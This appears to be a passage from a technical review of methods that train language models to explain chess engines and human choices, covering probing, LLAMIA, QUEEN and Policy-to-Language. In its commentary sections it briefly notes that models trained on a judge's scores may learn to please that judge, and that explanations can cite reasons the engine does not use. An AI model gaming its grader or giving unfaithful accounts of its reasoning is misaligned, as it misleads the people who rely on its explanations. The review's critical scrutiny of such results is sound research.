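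Nobody knows the real reasons for people's choices, so it is harder to establish whether the text explains them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues therefore also trained students on artificial choices that followed a known rule. When the rule was to take the option with the higher average payout, the student's texts soon focused on calculating averages. When the choices were random, the texts turned into gibberish and the predictions settled at 50 percent.

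A third rule depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had. If A had one outcome and B had two, two thirds of the imaginary people chose A, whatever the amounts. The student's reward rose to about 0.97 out of 1, so its average error was about three percentage points. Its texts mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the reasons it gave. The researchers suggest that the prompt was partly responsible, since it still described the task as predicting people's choices.

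This is the most informative test in the paper, because the true rule is known. The texts clearly respond to the data, but a student can predict a policy almost perfectly while often giving reasons the policy doesn't use. The same could be true of its explanations of real people, which mostly mention average payouts and dislike of risk. The data also combine many people's choices, so "people avoid risk" may help predict the 71 percent even if it isn't why any particular person chose as they did.

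In a small study, 20 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared reasoning from the trained and untrained models with the predictions removed. They judged the trained model's to be more reasonable in 61.5 percent of comparisons. This is modest evidence that the trained model's reasoning is plausible, but the participants could not check whether it was faithful.

As in chess, the results depended on what the model already knew. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, had an error of 0.0526 after reinforcement learning but only 0.0162 after direct fine-tuning, and it failed to calculate average payouts in its texts. The researchers acknowledge that this method would probably not have discovered prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles, if the model had never read about it. The method would have the same problem with an expert that decides in a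 way nobody has described.

### Rewarding what a reader can infer

A student that ignores its own reasoning can still earn the full reward for matching the expert. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Policy-to-Language, that avoids this by using a second language model to test the explanation. The student sees the situation but not the expert's decision, and writes an explanation. The second model reads the situation and the explanation, then estimates the probability of each possible decision. The student earns a higher reward when the second model gives a high probability to the expert's decision.

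Each sentence's reward is the change in that probability when the reader sees the sentence. Suppose the probability is 0.25 before the explanation and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.80 after its first, second and third sentences. The rewards are then 0.15, −0.05 and 0.45. Training can therefore discourage the misleading second sentence even though the explanation as a whole succeeds.

Language models may misread an explanation that a person would understand, so the group doesn't use their probabilities directly. It trains a *rectified flow*, a network that learns to turn random numbers into samples from the data it was trained on, here the probabilities given by three reader models. If z₀ is a list of random numbers, one for each possible decision, and z₁ is a list of the reader's probabilities, training picks points on the straight line between them:

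z_t = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀, with t between 0 and 1.

The network takes the situation, the explanation and z_t as input and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. To score a new explanation, it starts from several sets of random numbers, follows the predicted directions, and averages the results for the expert's decision.

The paper argues that this partly removes the readers' errors, if those errors are random noise added to human judgments. Its main theorem can't be right as stated. If the flow starts from noise the same size as the readers' errors and fits the readers' scores perfectly, the theorem implies that its distance from human judgments is zero. But a perfect fit to the readers' scores would also reproduce their errors.

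The case for the flow therefore rests on the experiments. When GPT-4o was given the explanations, it correctly inferred the decision 76.4 percent of the time for units in the strategy game StarCraft II, 77.2 percent for professional exam questions and 80.4 percent for maths problems. Its accuracy was 64.0, 70.3 and 69.4 percent when the readers' probabilities served directly as the reward. In a study of 45 people who each read three samples, participants correctly inferred the answers to maths problems 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for the better of two other methods.

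An explanation could also succeed by stating the decision. When the researchers masked such statements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. However, a maths explanation that contains the full calculation still reveals the answer after masking.

For the exam questions and maths problems, the decision the reader has to infer appears to be the correct answer. A student can then score well by solving the problem, so these results are weak evidence that the student can explain a particular expert's policy. The StarCraft test is more relevant because its decisions come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Without any training on that policy, o3-mini wrote explanations that led GPT-4o to the right decision only 45.5 percent of the time.

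Even in StarCraft, the student only has to give a reason that leads to the policy's action, and has no access to how the policy chose it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues claim faithfulness only from a "functional and behavioral perspective", meaning that the explanations reproduce what the policy does. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned the student on explanations written by o1-mini, an OpenAI model that had been given the decisions.

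A reward can also depend on whether the reader makes a good decision. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns from about 21,000 human decisions to simulate how people respond to an explanation, and the explainer gets a higher reward when the simulated people decide well. This may be the right goal for a tool that gives advice, but an explanation that misdescribes how the tool reached its answer could still get the full reward if it leads people to the right choice.

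## Can a language model read the reasons inside the expert network?

When the expert is a neural network, its internal activations may encode some of the factors that led to its move. A language model could in principle base its explanation on these activations, but researchers first have to work out what they represent.

### Finding king safety with a probe

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. The group treated any function that gives a number for each position as a concept. One concept was king safety, which is how well protected a king is from attack. Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, has a function that scores it.

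A *linear probe* tries to predict that number from the activations of one layer:

g(z) = w · z + b.

Here z is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1. The predicted king safety would be 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that gave the smallest squared error on about 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then scored the probe on 30,000 other positions:

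r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, r² is 0.75.

The probe has to be simple because the board already determines king safety. A powerful enough probe could work it out from the locations of the pieces, regardless of what the network had computed. A weighted sum can succeed only if the network has put the information in a form that is easy to read. As controls, the group also trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which probes an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, likewise compares a probe's accuracy on a concept with its accuracy on a random task.

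Probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's activations. After ten layers of a trained network, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Probes for whether the opponent threatens mate grew more accurate throughout the network, which suggests that AlphaZero considers some of the opponent's moves even before it searches. For other concepts, such as the overall level of threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Probes for a few concepts, many of them about pawns, were never accurate.

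The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for a capture that its search will find anyway, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently does.

The group also used the concept scores to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of each position at different stages of training. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) became a useful predictor after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and king safety after about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between different versions before he saw these results. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests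 that what the probes measured is related to how AlphaZero plays.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about king safety, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The network might instead represent something that usually accompanies king safety, such as pawns in front of the king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also makes it hard to tell fever from a high white-cell count in the hospital log.

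An intervention could settle the question, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may put the network in a state it would never reach in a game.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this second approach in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a version of Leela Chess Zero that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the original solution no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered position. If the network gave the right move a lower probability, the replaced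 activations must have influenced its output.

The activations for squares involved in future moves were unusually important to Leela's choice of move. In this report's opening example, the equivalent would be that the activations for g7, where the queen gives mate on its second move, affect whether Leela plays queen takes f7 on its first. The group also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

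This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activations changed the network's preference. It could support an explanation such as "Leela took on f7 partly because of the mate on g7." But the experiments used puzzles with forced solutions, so they don't show that Leela looks ahead in the same way in quieter positions.

McGrath's and Jenner's groups both looked for things that people already had words for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from a human list. They looked for patterns of activations that separated positions on the lines AlphaZero preferred from positions on lines its search had rejected. They kept the patterns that could be taught to another network and were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

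Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is encouraging, but four players are too few to establish how large the effect is, and practice may have helped. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without an explanation in words. A language model would have to describe such a concept in terms that people invented for other ideas.

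### Passing named concepts to a language model

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used probes to help GPT-4o comment on chess moves. Their method has four steps:

1. Stockfish 8 scores 200,000 positions on each concept. The top and bottom 5 percent become examples of its presence and absence, which gives 20,000 positions per concept.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate these examples using the activations in the last shared layer of a Leela network. The direction that separates them is the *concept vector*, and a position's score depends on how far it lies in that direction.
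3. To explain a move, the method scores the positions before and after it and ranks the concepts by how much their scores changed.
4. GPT-4o receives the top concepts, the engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the opponent's pieces. It also sees example comments and reasons step by step before it writes its own.

If White's king safety scored 1.2 before a Black move and 0.3 after it, while Black's mobility rose from 0.5 to 0.6, king safety would rank first. In one of the paper's examples, Black's queen moves to d3 and the method selects pawns, Black's passed pawns, and White's king safety. (A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way.) The resulting comment is that the queen supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3.

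The classifiers were right 91 percent of the time on average, and at least 94 percent of the time for king safety. But the examples came from the two extremes of each concept, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on the 90 percent of positions in between, where many of the moves that need explaining will fall.

Five players with chess.com ratings above 1500 judged comments on 50 moves from the GameKnot forum. The table gives their average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

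| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model by Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

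Concepts made GPT-4o's comments roughly as correct as the forum members' and much more complete. The players agreed moderately well about correctness (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less about the other qualities (0.18 to 0.24).

Concepts reduced references to illegal moves or missing pieces from 28 to 20 percent, and misunderstandings of immediate tactics from 40 to 26 percent. But errors about long-term advantages went from 26 to 28 percent, even though terms like "space" and "king safety" mostly describe such advantages.

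Kim and colleagues also built GCC-Eval, an automatic judge that uses a language model to score each comment. It gives the model engine analysis for scoring relevance and completeness. Its scores correlated with the players' at 0.40 for relevance and 0.56 for completeness. Measures of word overlap with the forum comments mostly correlated negatively with the players' scores. The comments based on concepts scored highest on all four of GCC-Eval's scales, including 0.89 for relevance and 0.54 for completeness, but none of the scales measures correctness.

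The experiments don't show that looking inside Leela improved the comments. The concepts come from Stockfish 8, which could score the positions before and after a move directly, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such scores would be more accurate. They prefer Leela's activations because these may contain knowledge that people lack and could help find the cause of a network's mistakes. These are good reasons for future work, but they used only Stockfish's concepts in this study and didn't test whether Stockfish's scores would have produced equally good comments.

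### Feeding the activations to the language model

A list of concepts contains only what someone thought to look for. LLAMIA, the model introduced in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, avoids this limit by giving a language model the engine's activations directly. QUEEN, a chess model covered in the next section, also connects a language model to an engine's encoder.

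A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In the largest version of LLAMIA, which uses Qwen3-14B, an embedding has 5,120 numbers. When the language model requests information about a position, a small network called the *bridge* takes 1,024 activations from the fourteenth of Leela's 15 layers and turns them into 32 embeddings. The language model processes these like extra tokens, although they don't correspond to words. It can also try a move on the board, request new tokens for the resulting position, and compare the two positions.

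The training has two stages, and Leela stays fixed throughout:

1. Only the bridge learns. It sees about five million positions with Leela's outputs, and training adjusts it until the unchanged language model can use the 32 tokens to answer questions about a position, mainly by naming Leela's preferred move.
2. The bridge and the language model learn together by reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. Each task has its own reward, such as how close a predicted puzzle rating is to the real one.

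For comparison, the researchers trained LLAMIA-Verb, a text-only version with the same language model, engine, tasks and reinforcement learning. Both versions receive a text reply of about 150 tokens listing the engine's top moves with their probabilities and evaluations, but only LLAMIA also receives the 32 tokens. The difference between their scores, called *verbalization debt*, measures the performance lost when the engine's internal state reaches the language model only as text.

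The tasks include predicting which move a player with a given rating would make, both in ordinary online games and in less familiar conditions such as time pressure. Other tasks are to rank puzzles by difficulty or by how interesting Lichess users find them, explain single moves, and comment on whole games. The table uses the paper's summary results, with scores multiplied by 100 where needed.

| Task | Text only (14B) | LLAMIA (14B) | Debt at 4B | Debt at 8B | Debt at 14B |
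|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves, ordinary games | 45 | 53 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Human moves, unfamiliar conditions | 39 | 49 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Puzzle difficulty | 45 | 71 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Puzzle interest | 8 | 52 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Explaining a move | 33.2 | 45.8 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Commenting on a game | 40 | 75 | 29 | 32 | 35 |

The rows use different measures, so a debt of 26 on one task isn't necessarily worse than a debt of 10 on another. The first two rows give the percentage of moves predicted correctly, and the puzzle scores are rank correlations. The score for explaining a move measures word overlap with human explanations, and GPT-4o scored the commentary.

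The figures in the paper's detailed tables differ from this summary. There, the 14B model scores 57 on human moves in unfamiliar conditions, 67 on puzzle difficulty and 50.3 on explaining moves, which would make the debts 18, 22 and 17.1. LLAMIA scores higher in every case, but the exact sizes of the debts are unreliable. Using a larger language model didn't remove the debt on any task.

Several controls suggest that the advantage comes from Leela's activations. When the researchers filled the 32 places with the output of a network that encodes the board but doesn't play, the commentary score was 29. When they replaced eight of LLAMIA's 32 tokens with tokens from unrelated positions during training, the score fell from 75 to 63. A version that received the tokens without the text reply scored 73, so the reply added little. The approach also worked in Go, where the 14B model predicted 48 and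 50 percent of human moves at two skill levels, compared with 36 and 39 percent for the text-only version.

The result for puzzle interest is harder to understand. A small network trained directly on Leela's activations could not rank puzzles by interest (a correlation of −0.07), and a language model trained without the engine did little better (0.07), but LLAMIA reached 0.52. According to the paper, the task needs both the engine's representation of the position and the language model's knowledge of people. This may be right, but the gap is large enough that an independent replication would be valuable.

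### How much text could carry

The paper's conclusion that text is a "structural bottleneck" goes further than the comparison allows. LLAMIA-Verb shows only how much is lost with one kind of short text reply. The paper attributes much of the debt to the short summary leaving out the engine's probabilities for all legal moves, but a program could print those as text, so a longer reply might reduce the debt considerably. When the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite a fixed template of engine statistics in more natural language, the commentary score rose only from 31 to 39, but the rewrite added little information about the position.

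Another weakness of the commentary scores is that GPT-4o's judgment was also the reward during reinforcement learning, so training may have taught the models to write commentary that GPT-4o scores highly. This can't explain the whole difference between the two versions, because both had the same reward, but LLAMIA may have been better at learning what raises GPT-4o's scores.

A human study provides a more independent check. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two 14B models' comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72 percent of the 180 comparisons and the text-only model's in 18 percent, with no preference in the rest. On a five-point scale, they gave LLAMIA's comments 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, and the text-only model's 3.2 and 2.5.

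The players also estimated who was winning after reading a comment. In complex positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's evaluation at 0.69 after LLAMIA's comments and 0.28 after the text-only model's. In simple positions, the figures were 0.82 and 0.79. The researchers regard the wider gap in complex positions as the clearest human evidence of verbalization debt. However, each level of complexity had at most five positions, so one or two unusual positions could have produced much of the difference.

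### Is the explanation true of the engine?

Verbalization debt is good evidence that the text replies left out useful information, but it isn't evidence that LLAMIA's explanations describe how Leela chooses moves, even though the paper calls LLAMIA's access to the engine "faithful".

Kim and colleagues' method and LLAMIA were both tested mainly on people's decisions rather than the engine's own. The GameKnot moves came from forum members, and the commentary in LLAMIA's training and test data was mostly about games between people. Leela's activations can help a model understand a position from one of these games, but they can't contain the player's reasons.

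The rewards don't favour a faithful account of Leela's reasons either. LLAMIA gets a higher reward when GPT-4o, guided by a human transcript and the engine's best lines, rates its commentary highly. If Leela preferred a move because of a pattern that has no human name, but a commentator would have praised it for improving king safety, LLAMIA would probably get a higher reward for mentioning king safety.

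A language model can misstate correct information it is given. GPT-4o still referred to illegal moves or missing pieces in 20 percent of comments when it had the concepts and a list of attacks. What LLAMIA takes from Leela's activations also depends on its instructions. In a position with a possible mate, it attended mostly to the squares involved in the mate when asked to play like someone rated 2000, and more to material when the rating was 1100, although the activations were the same. This helps LLAMIA imitate different players, but its account of a position may reflect the request as much as the engine.

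Replacing some of the 32 tokens with unrelated ones lowered LLAMIA's scores, which shows that the tokens matter overall. Checking a particular explanation would require a more specific intervention. If LLAMIA wrote that Leela took on f7 because of the mate on g7, researchers could alter the activations for g7, as Jenner and colleagues did. The explanation would be more credible if Leela then became less likely to take on f7 and LLAMIA stopped mentioning the mate. If Leela still chose that move, the mate was probably not its reason.

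## How are explanations built from an expert's search?

A search tree is easier to put into words than a network's activations, because it already consists of moves, replies and scores. An explanation can describe the few lines of play that determined the choice. Bhaskar and colleagues' chess model, QUEEN, learns from such explanations.

### From a tree to an explanation

Suppose White has three possible moves and an engine considers two replies to each. It scores the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. The numbers are invented.

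| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Castles | Brings out a bishop | +0.5 |
| Castles | Pushes a pawn | +0.9 |
| Knight takes a pawn | Castles | +1.2 |
| Knight takes a pawn | Traps the knight | −2.0 |
| Queen retreats | Brings out a bishop | 0.0 |
| Queen retreats | Pushes a pawn | +0.3 |

The engine works backwards from these scores. Black would choose the reply with the lowest score, so castling is worth +0.5, taking the pawn −2.0 and retreating 0.0. White takes the highest of these and castles. If V is the value of a position for the player whose turn it is, the rule is

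V(position) = max [−V(position after a move)],

where the maximum runs over the possible moves. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent. This is a simple form of the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it.

The tree supports this explanation: "White should castle. Black's best reply is to bring out a bishop, which leaves White half a pawn ahead. Taking the pawn looks good, but Black can trap the knight, and White ends up two pawns behind. If the queen retreats, the game is equal."

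Anyone with the tree can check that the moves in this text are legal, that each reply is the best one the engine found, and that the scores match. Rejecting a move takes less evidence than recommending one. One strong reply is enough to reject a move, so an engine that already has +0.5 from castling can stop examining the capture once it finds the trap. To recommend castling, it has to consider every reply Black could make.

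The tree doesn't show why the position after castling is worth half a pawn. Searching further only replaces that number with scores of later positions. If the search reaches the end of the game, there is no score left to explain, as in the opening example, where White mates after either king move. Otherwise, the explanation has to account for the score itself. That is possible if the engine adds up hand-written terms for material and king safety, as Deep Blue did, but much harder if the score comes from a neural network.

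An explanation also leaves out most of a real tree. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking four single moves ahead gives 810,000 final positions, and a reader can follow perhaps three or four lines. (A later section covers how Cui, Ling and Ng test trees of chess strategies written in words.)

### Engine lines and recorded searches

Researchers gave commentary programs move sequences from chess engines before large language models were common. In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) trained a small neural engine together with the network that wrote the comments. The program commented on plans by having the engine play both sides for several moves and basing its text on those moves. It compared moves using the one played and the one the engine preferred.

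Zang and colleagues tried two engines. The stronger one won 44 of 100 games against the weaker and lost one. With the stronger engine, the comments were closer to those of forum members on 14 of 15 automatic scores, and human raters gave them 3.49 out of 5 for insight, compared with 3.32 with the weaker engine. This is modest evidence that better play leads to better comments. Comments from fixed templates had the highest accuracy rating, 4.03 compared with 3.88 for the forum members, since a program can be accurate by saying very little. They scored only 3.02 for insight.

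Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, used a chess engine to judge moves and a language model to write the comments. They labelled 373,919 forum comments with tags such as "mistake" or a suggested move, and trained the language model to write a comment that fits the tags. For a new move, the engine, Leela, supplies the tags. It estimates how much the move lowers the chance of winning compared with the best move, and the size of the drop determines whether the move is tagged "good", "mistake" or something else.

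Crowdworkers preferred these comments to those of the earlier model by Jhamtani and colleagues in at least 72 percent of comparisons. They preferred them to comments from the same language model without tags in only 54 to 59 percent, so Leela's contribution was much smaller than the first comparison suggests. In one printed example, the comment correctly marks a move as good but gives a false reason, that two of White's rooks can't move. Leela had supplied only the verdict, so the language model had to make up the reason.

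A student can also learn the search itself. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained networks to reproduce an expert's intermediate steps before its action. In a maze, the expert spreads outward from the start until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back. The group saved a grid of the visited squares at each step, x₀ to x_L, and trained a network to predict each grid from the one before. The action comes from the last grid:

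p(a, x | s) = p(x₀ | s) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_L | x_{L−1}) × p(a | x_L).

Behaviour cloning never reached the goal on new mazes of 32 by 32 squares, although it succeeded on nearly all the training mazes. The paper reports 100 percent success for procedure cloning. A network that predicted the grids as a side task and chose its action separately also failed on the larger mazes, so computing the action from the steps mattered. This design makes the predicted grids faithful to how the student chooses its move, which prose explanations rarely are, because changing the last grid can change the move.

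But the record isn't an explanation in words, and someone has to decide which steps to save. For small arcade games, where the expert's search was too complicated to record in full, the group kept only the best line the search found and the position at the end. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to chess puzzles. Its model writes out candidate lines in move notation, not ordinary language, before choosing one.

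### Connecting QUEEN to an engine

QUEEN combines Leela with SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters. Like LLAMIA, it reads Leela's activations, but it does so at 16 points inside the language model instead of through 32 extra tokens. At each point, a *cross-attention* block compares the numbers for the current token with Leela's numbers for each of the 64 squares. It gives the squares that match best the highest weights and updates the token's numbers h to

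h + tanh(α) × (weighted sum over the squares).

The number α starts at zero, so at first the block adds nothing and the language model works as before. Blocks near the start of the language model read Leela's early layers, and later blocks read later layers. The model can therefore use the activations for f7 when it writes about f7.

SmolLM3 can't interpret these numbers without training. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the blocks in four stages on questions that a program can generate and answer. They kept Leela and the language model fixed, except for new tokens for the squares and pieces.

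| What the questions cover | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight given moves | After bishop to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves after one to eight given moves | After pawn e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

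The high accuracy on later positions far exceeds that of the untrained models in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, although those models had the harder task of writing out the whole position.

The group then fine-tuned the model on the 8,602 explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol. These taught it the format: a prose analysis followed by a best move, a principal variation, up to four promising moves and an evaluation. After this step, the model wrote fluently but often recommended poor or illegal moves.

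### Five steps, seven times

To improve the model, the group repeated a loop seven times:

1. **Sample.** Collect roughly 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles, and games between the current model and Stockfish.
2. **Generate.** Have the model name three promising moves in each position. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, replace the worst with Stockfish's own choice. Then have the model explain each of the three positions that follow.
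3. **Recurse.** If one of these explanations recommends an illegal move or one that costs at least 10 percentage points of expected win rate, or if its evaluation is that far from Stockfish's, start again from that position. Give up after five attempts.
4. **Merge.** Have another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combine the three explanations into one for the starting position, without adding any analysis of its own.
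5. **Train.** Compare the merged principal variation with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. Drop the merged explanation if its move is worse or illegal, and fine-tune the model on the rest, usually about 250,000 examples.

The small tree shows how a merge works. Suppose the model names three promising moves: castling, taking the pawn, and retreating the queen. It then explains each resulting position from Black's side, because Black moves next.

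| Position after | Evaluation for Black | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Castling | −0.5 | Black should bring out a bishop, but White has more space |
| Knight takes pawn | +2.0 | Black should trap the knight, which has no safe square |
| Queen retreats | 0.0 | Black should bring out a bishop, with an equal game |

The best move for White is the one with the lowest evaluation for Black, so Qwen must recommend castling. It might write: "White should castle. Black's best reply is to bring out a bishop, and White keeps more space. Taking the pawn is worse because Black traps the knight, which has no safe square. If the queen retreats, the game is equal." The new principal variation is castling followed by the line from the first explanation. The group also replaces the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's.

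Suppose the model had overlooked the trap and rated the position after the capture at −1.2 for Black. The capture would then have the lowest number and win the comparison. But Stockfish's evaluation would be far from −1.2, so the loop would move to the position after the capture and try to produce a training example there. Once the model has learned about the trap, it can consider the trap when explaining the earlier position. Each round can in principle extend the model's look-ahead, even though the model writes its final explanations without search.

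*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a Bellman update in words. A language model describes what a move leads to, combines this with a written evaluation of the next state, and merges several such texts into an evaluation of the current state. It then chooses a move by reasoning about the written evaluations. QUEEN's loop instead uses the numbers to choose the move, and its merging prompt requires Qwen to follow the arithmetic even if the prose about another move sounds more favourable.

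The term "self-improvement" understates Stockfish's role in the loop. Stockfish supplies moves, rejects bad explanations, cuts lines off before their first serious mistake and corrects the evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues also propose the method for robotics and computer use, but those fields would need a comparable evaluator and a way to try out actions.

### Playing strength and the quality of the explanations

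The model's estimated rating rose from 1782 after the first fine-tuning to 2697 after seven rounds. The ratings in between were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559. Each estimate comes from 32 games against eight engines and is uncertain by about 70 points either way, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 could be chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be. The median Grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, which Lichess uses for fast games.

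The group also tested 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the first move was not a mistake, and the percentage in which the whole principal variation contained no mistakes.

| Model | Rating | Puzzles: first move | Puzzles: whole line | Ordinary positions: first move | Ordinary positions: whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
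| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 97.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 86.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5 | 35.6 | 73.6 | 47.1 |
| C1 | 514 | 43.2 | – | 38.8 | – |

QUEEN is clearly the best at choosing moves. C1, the puzzle solver trained by Master Distillation, lost all 32 of its games, so its rating is only approximate. It trained only on puzzles, which probably explains why it did even worse on ordinary positions.

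QUEEN's lead is much smaller for whole lines, and its two-point advantage over Gemini on puzzles could be chance. In 23 percent of the puzzles and 31 percent of the ordinary positions, QUEEN recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a line that contained a mistake. Gemini did this in 16 and 26 percent. Longer lines offer more chances for error, so this doesn't prove that QUEEN analyses less well, but a good recommendation from QUEEN is weak evidence that the line supporting it is sound.

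GPT-5.6-Sol, with access to Stockfish's analysis, scored the prose from 1 to 5. For the moves and variations discussed, QUEEN scored 3.51, the same as GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations and close to Gemini's 3.55. For the use of chess concepts, such as forks and outposts, QUEEN scored only 2.76, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol, 3.30 for Gemini, 2.94 for Luna and 2.16 for C1. On this scale, 3 means that an explanation is generally right but has serious errors about patterns, and 2 means that such errors make up most of it. GPT-5.6-Sol may have scored its own writing too highly, but that wouldn't explain why QUEEN also scored lower than Gemini and Luna.

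The paper's conclusion that QUEEN's prose is comparable in coherence to the leading models' therefore holds for its variations but not for its concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the merging step carries false claims about patterns from one round to the next. This is very plausible, because Stockfish can reject a bad move or a wrong evaluation, but nothing checks a phrase like "White has more space", and Qwen has instructions not to correct the chess. In the paper's sample, QUEEN writes that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

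### Which parts matter

The group tested the system without each of two parts, after the first fine-tuning and before any rounds of the loop. With both parts, the model chose an acceptable first move in 73.9 percent of puzzles. This fell to 9.7 percent when a written list of the pieces and their squares replaced Leela. The list contained the same information about the position as Leela's input, so that drop must come from losing what Leela computes. When the group kept Leela but skipped the four stages of questions, the model chose an acceptable first move in only 1.3 percent of puzzles. How the two networks were connected mattered less. Placing 64 vectors from Leela in front of the text, which is closer to LLAMIA's design, gave 93.2 percent on the hardest questions instead of 96.07.

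The paper doesn't report a version trained on the same moves and lines without the prose, so, as with C1, we can't tell how much the explanations improved the model's play.

In another version, a program generated the first explanations instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. It built a small tree with Stockfish and used Maia, a network trained to imitate people, to add mistakes that a weak human player might make. It then used templates to turn the tree into sentences. To preserve the difference between rejecting a move and recommending one, the program labeled one line better than another only after presenting the relevant alternatives for both sides.

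This version had a rating of 2115 after the first fine-tuning and 2432, 2476 and 2497 after the next three rounds, compared with 1782, 2024, 2187 and 2346 for the original. This is somewhat surprising, because Dionisopoulos and colleagues had found that searches written out by a program were poor training data. The higher initial rating may be due more to the moves than to the sentences, because the program recommended moves that Stockfish preferred, while GPT-5.6-Sol's moves only had to avoid serious mistakes.

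Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN can learn to write high-quality explanations without a leading language model. The ratings support a similar conclusion about its play, but the paper gives no judge's scores for this version's explanations. Qwen also rewrote the explanations in every round, so a language model still influenced the wording.

The templates show that the scores at the end of a tree are hard to explain, even for a program with full access to the engine. To describe what a move achieves, the program names up to three terms, such as mobility or king safety, that changed most in Stockfish's old hand-written formula. But it scored the positions with Stockfish's neural network, which doesn't use that formula. So a sentence like "this gives the knight more scope" may be true of the position but not be the reason the engine gave it a high score.

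### Does the prose determine the move?

QUEEN could in principle take its move from Leela and then write a justification. To test whether it does, the group selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had an expected win rate within three percentage points of the best. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 percent of these positions. Its move was among the rest of Leela's top five in 39.1 percent of the positions and outside the top five in 14.7 percent.

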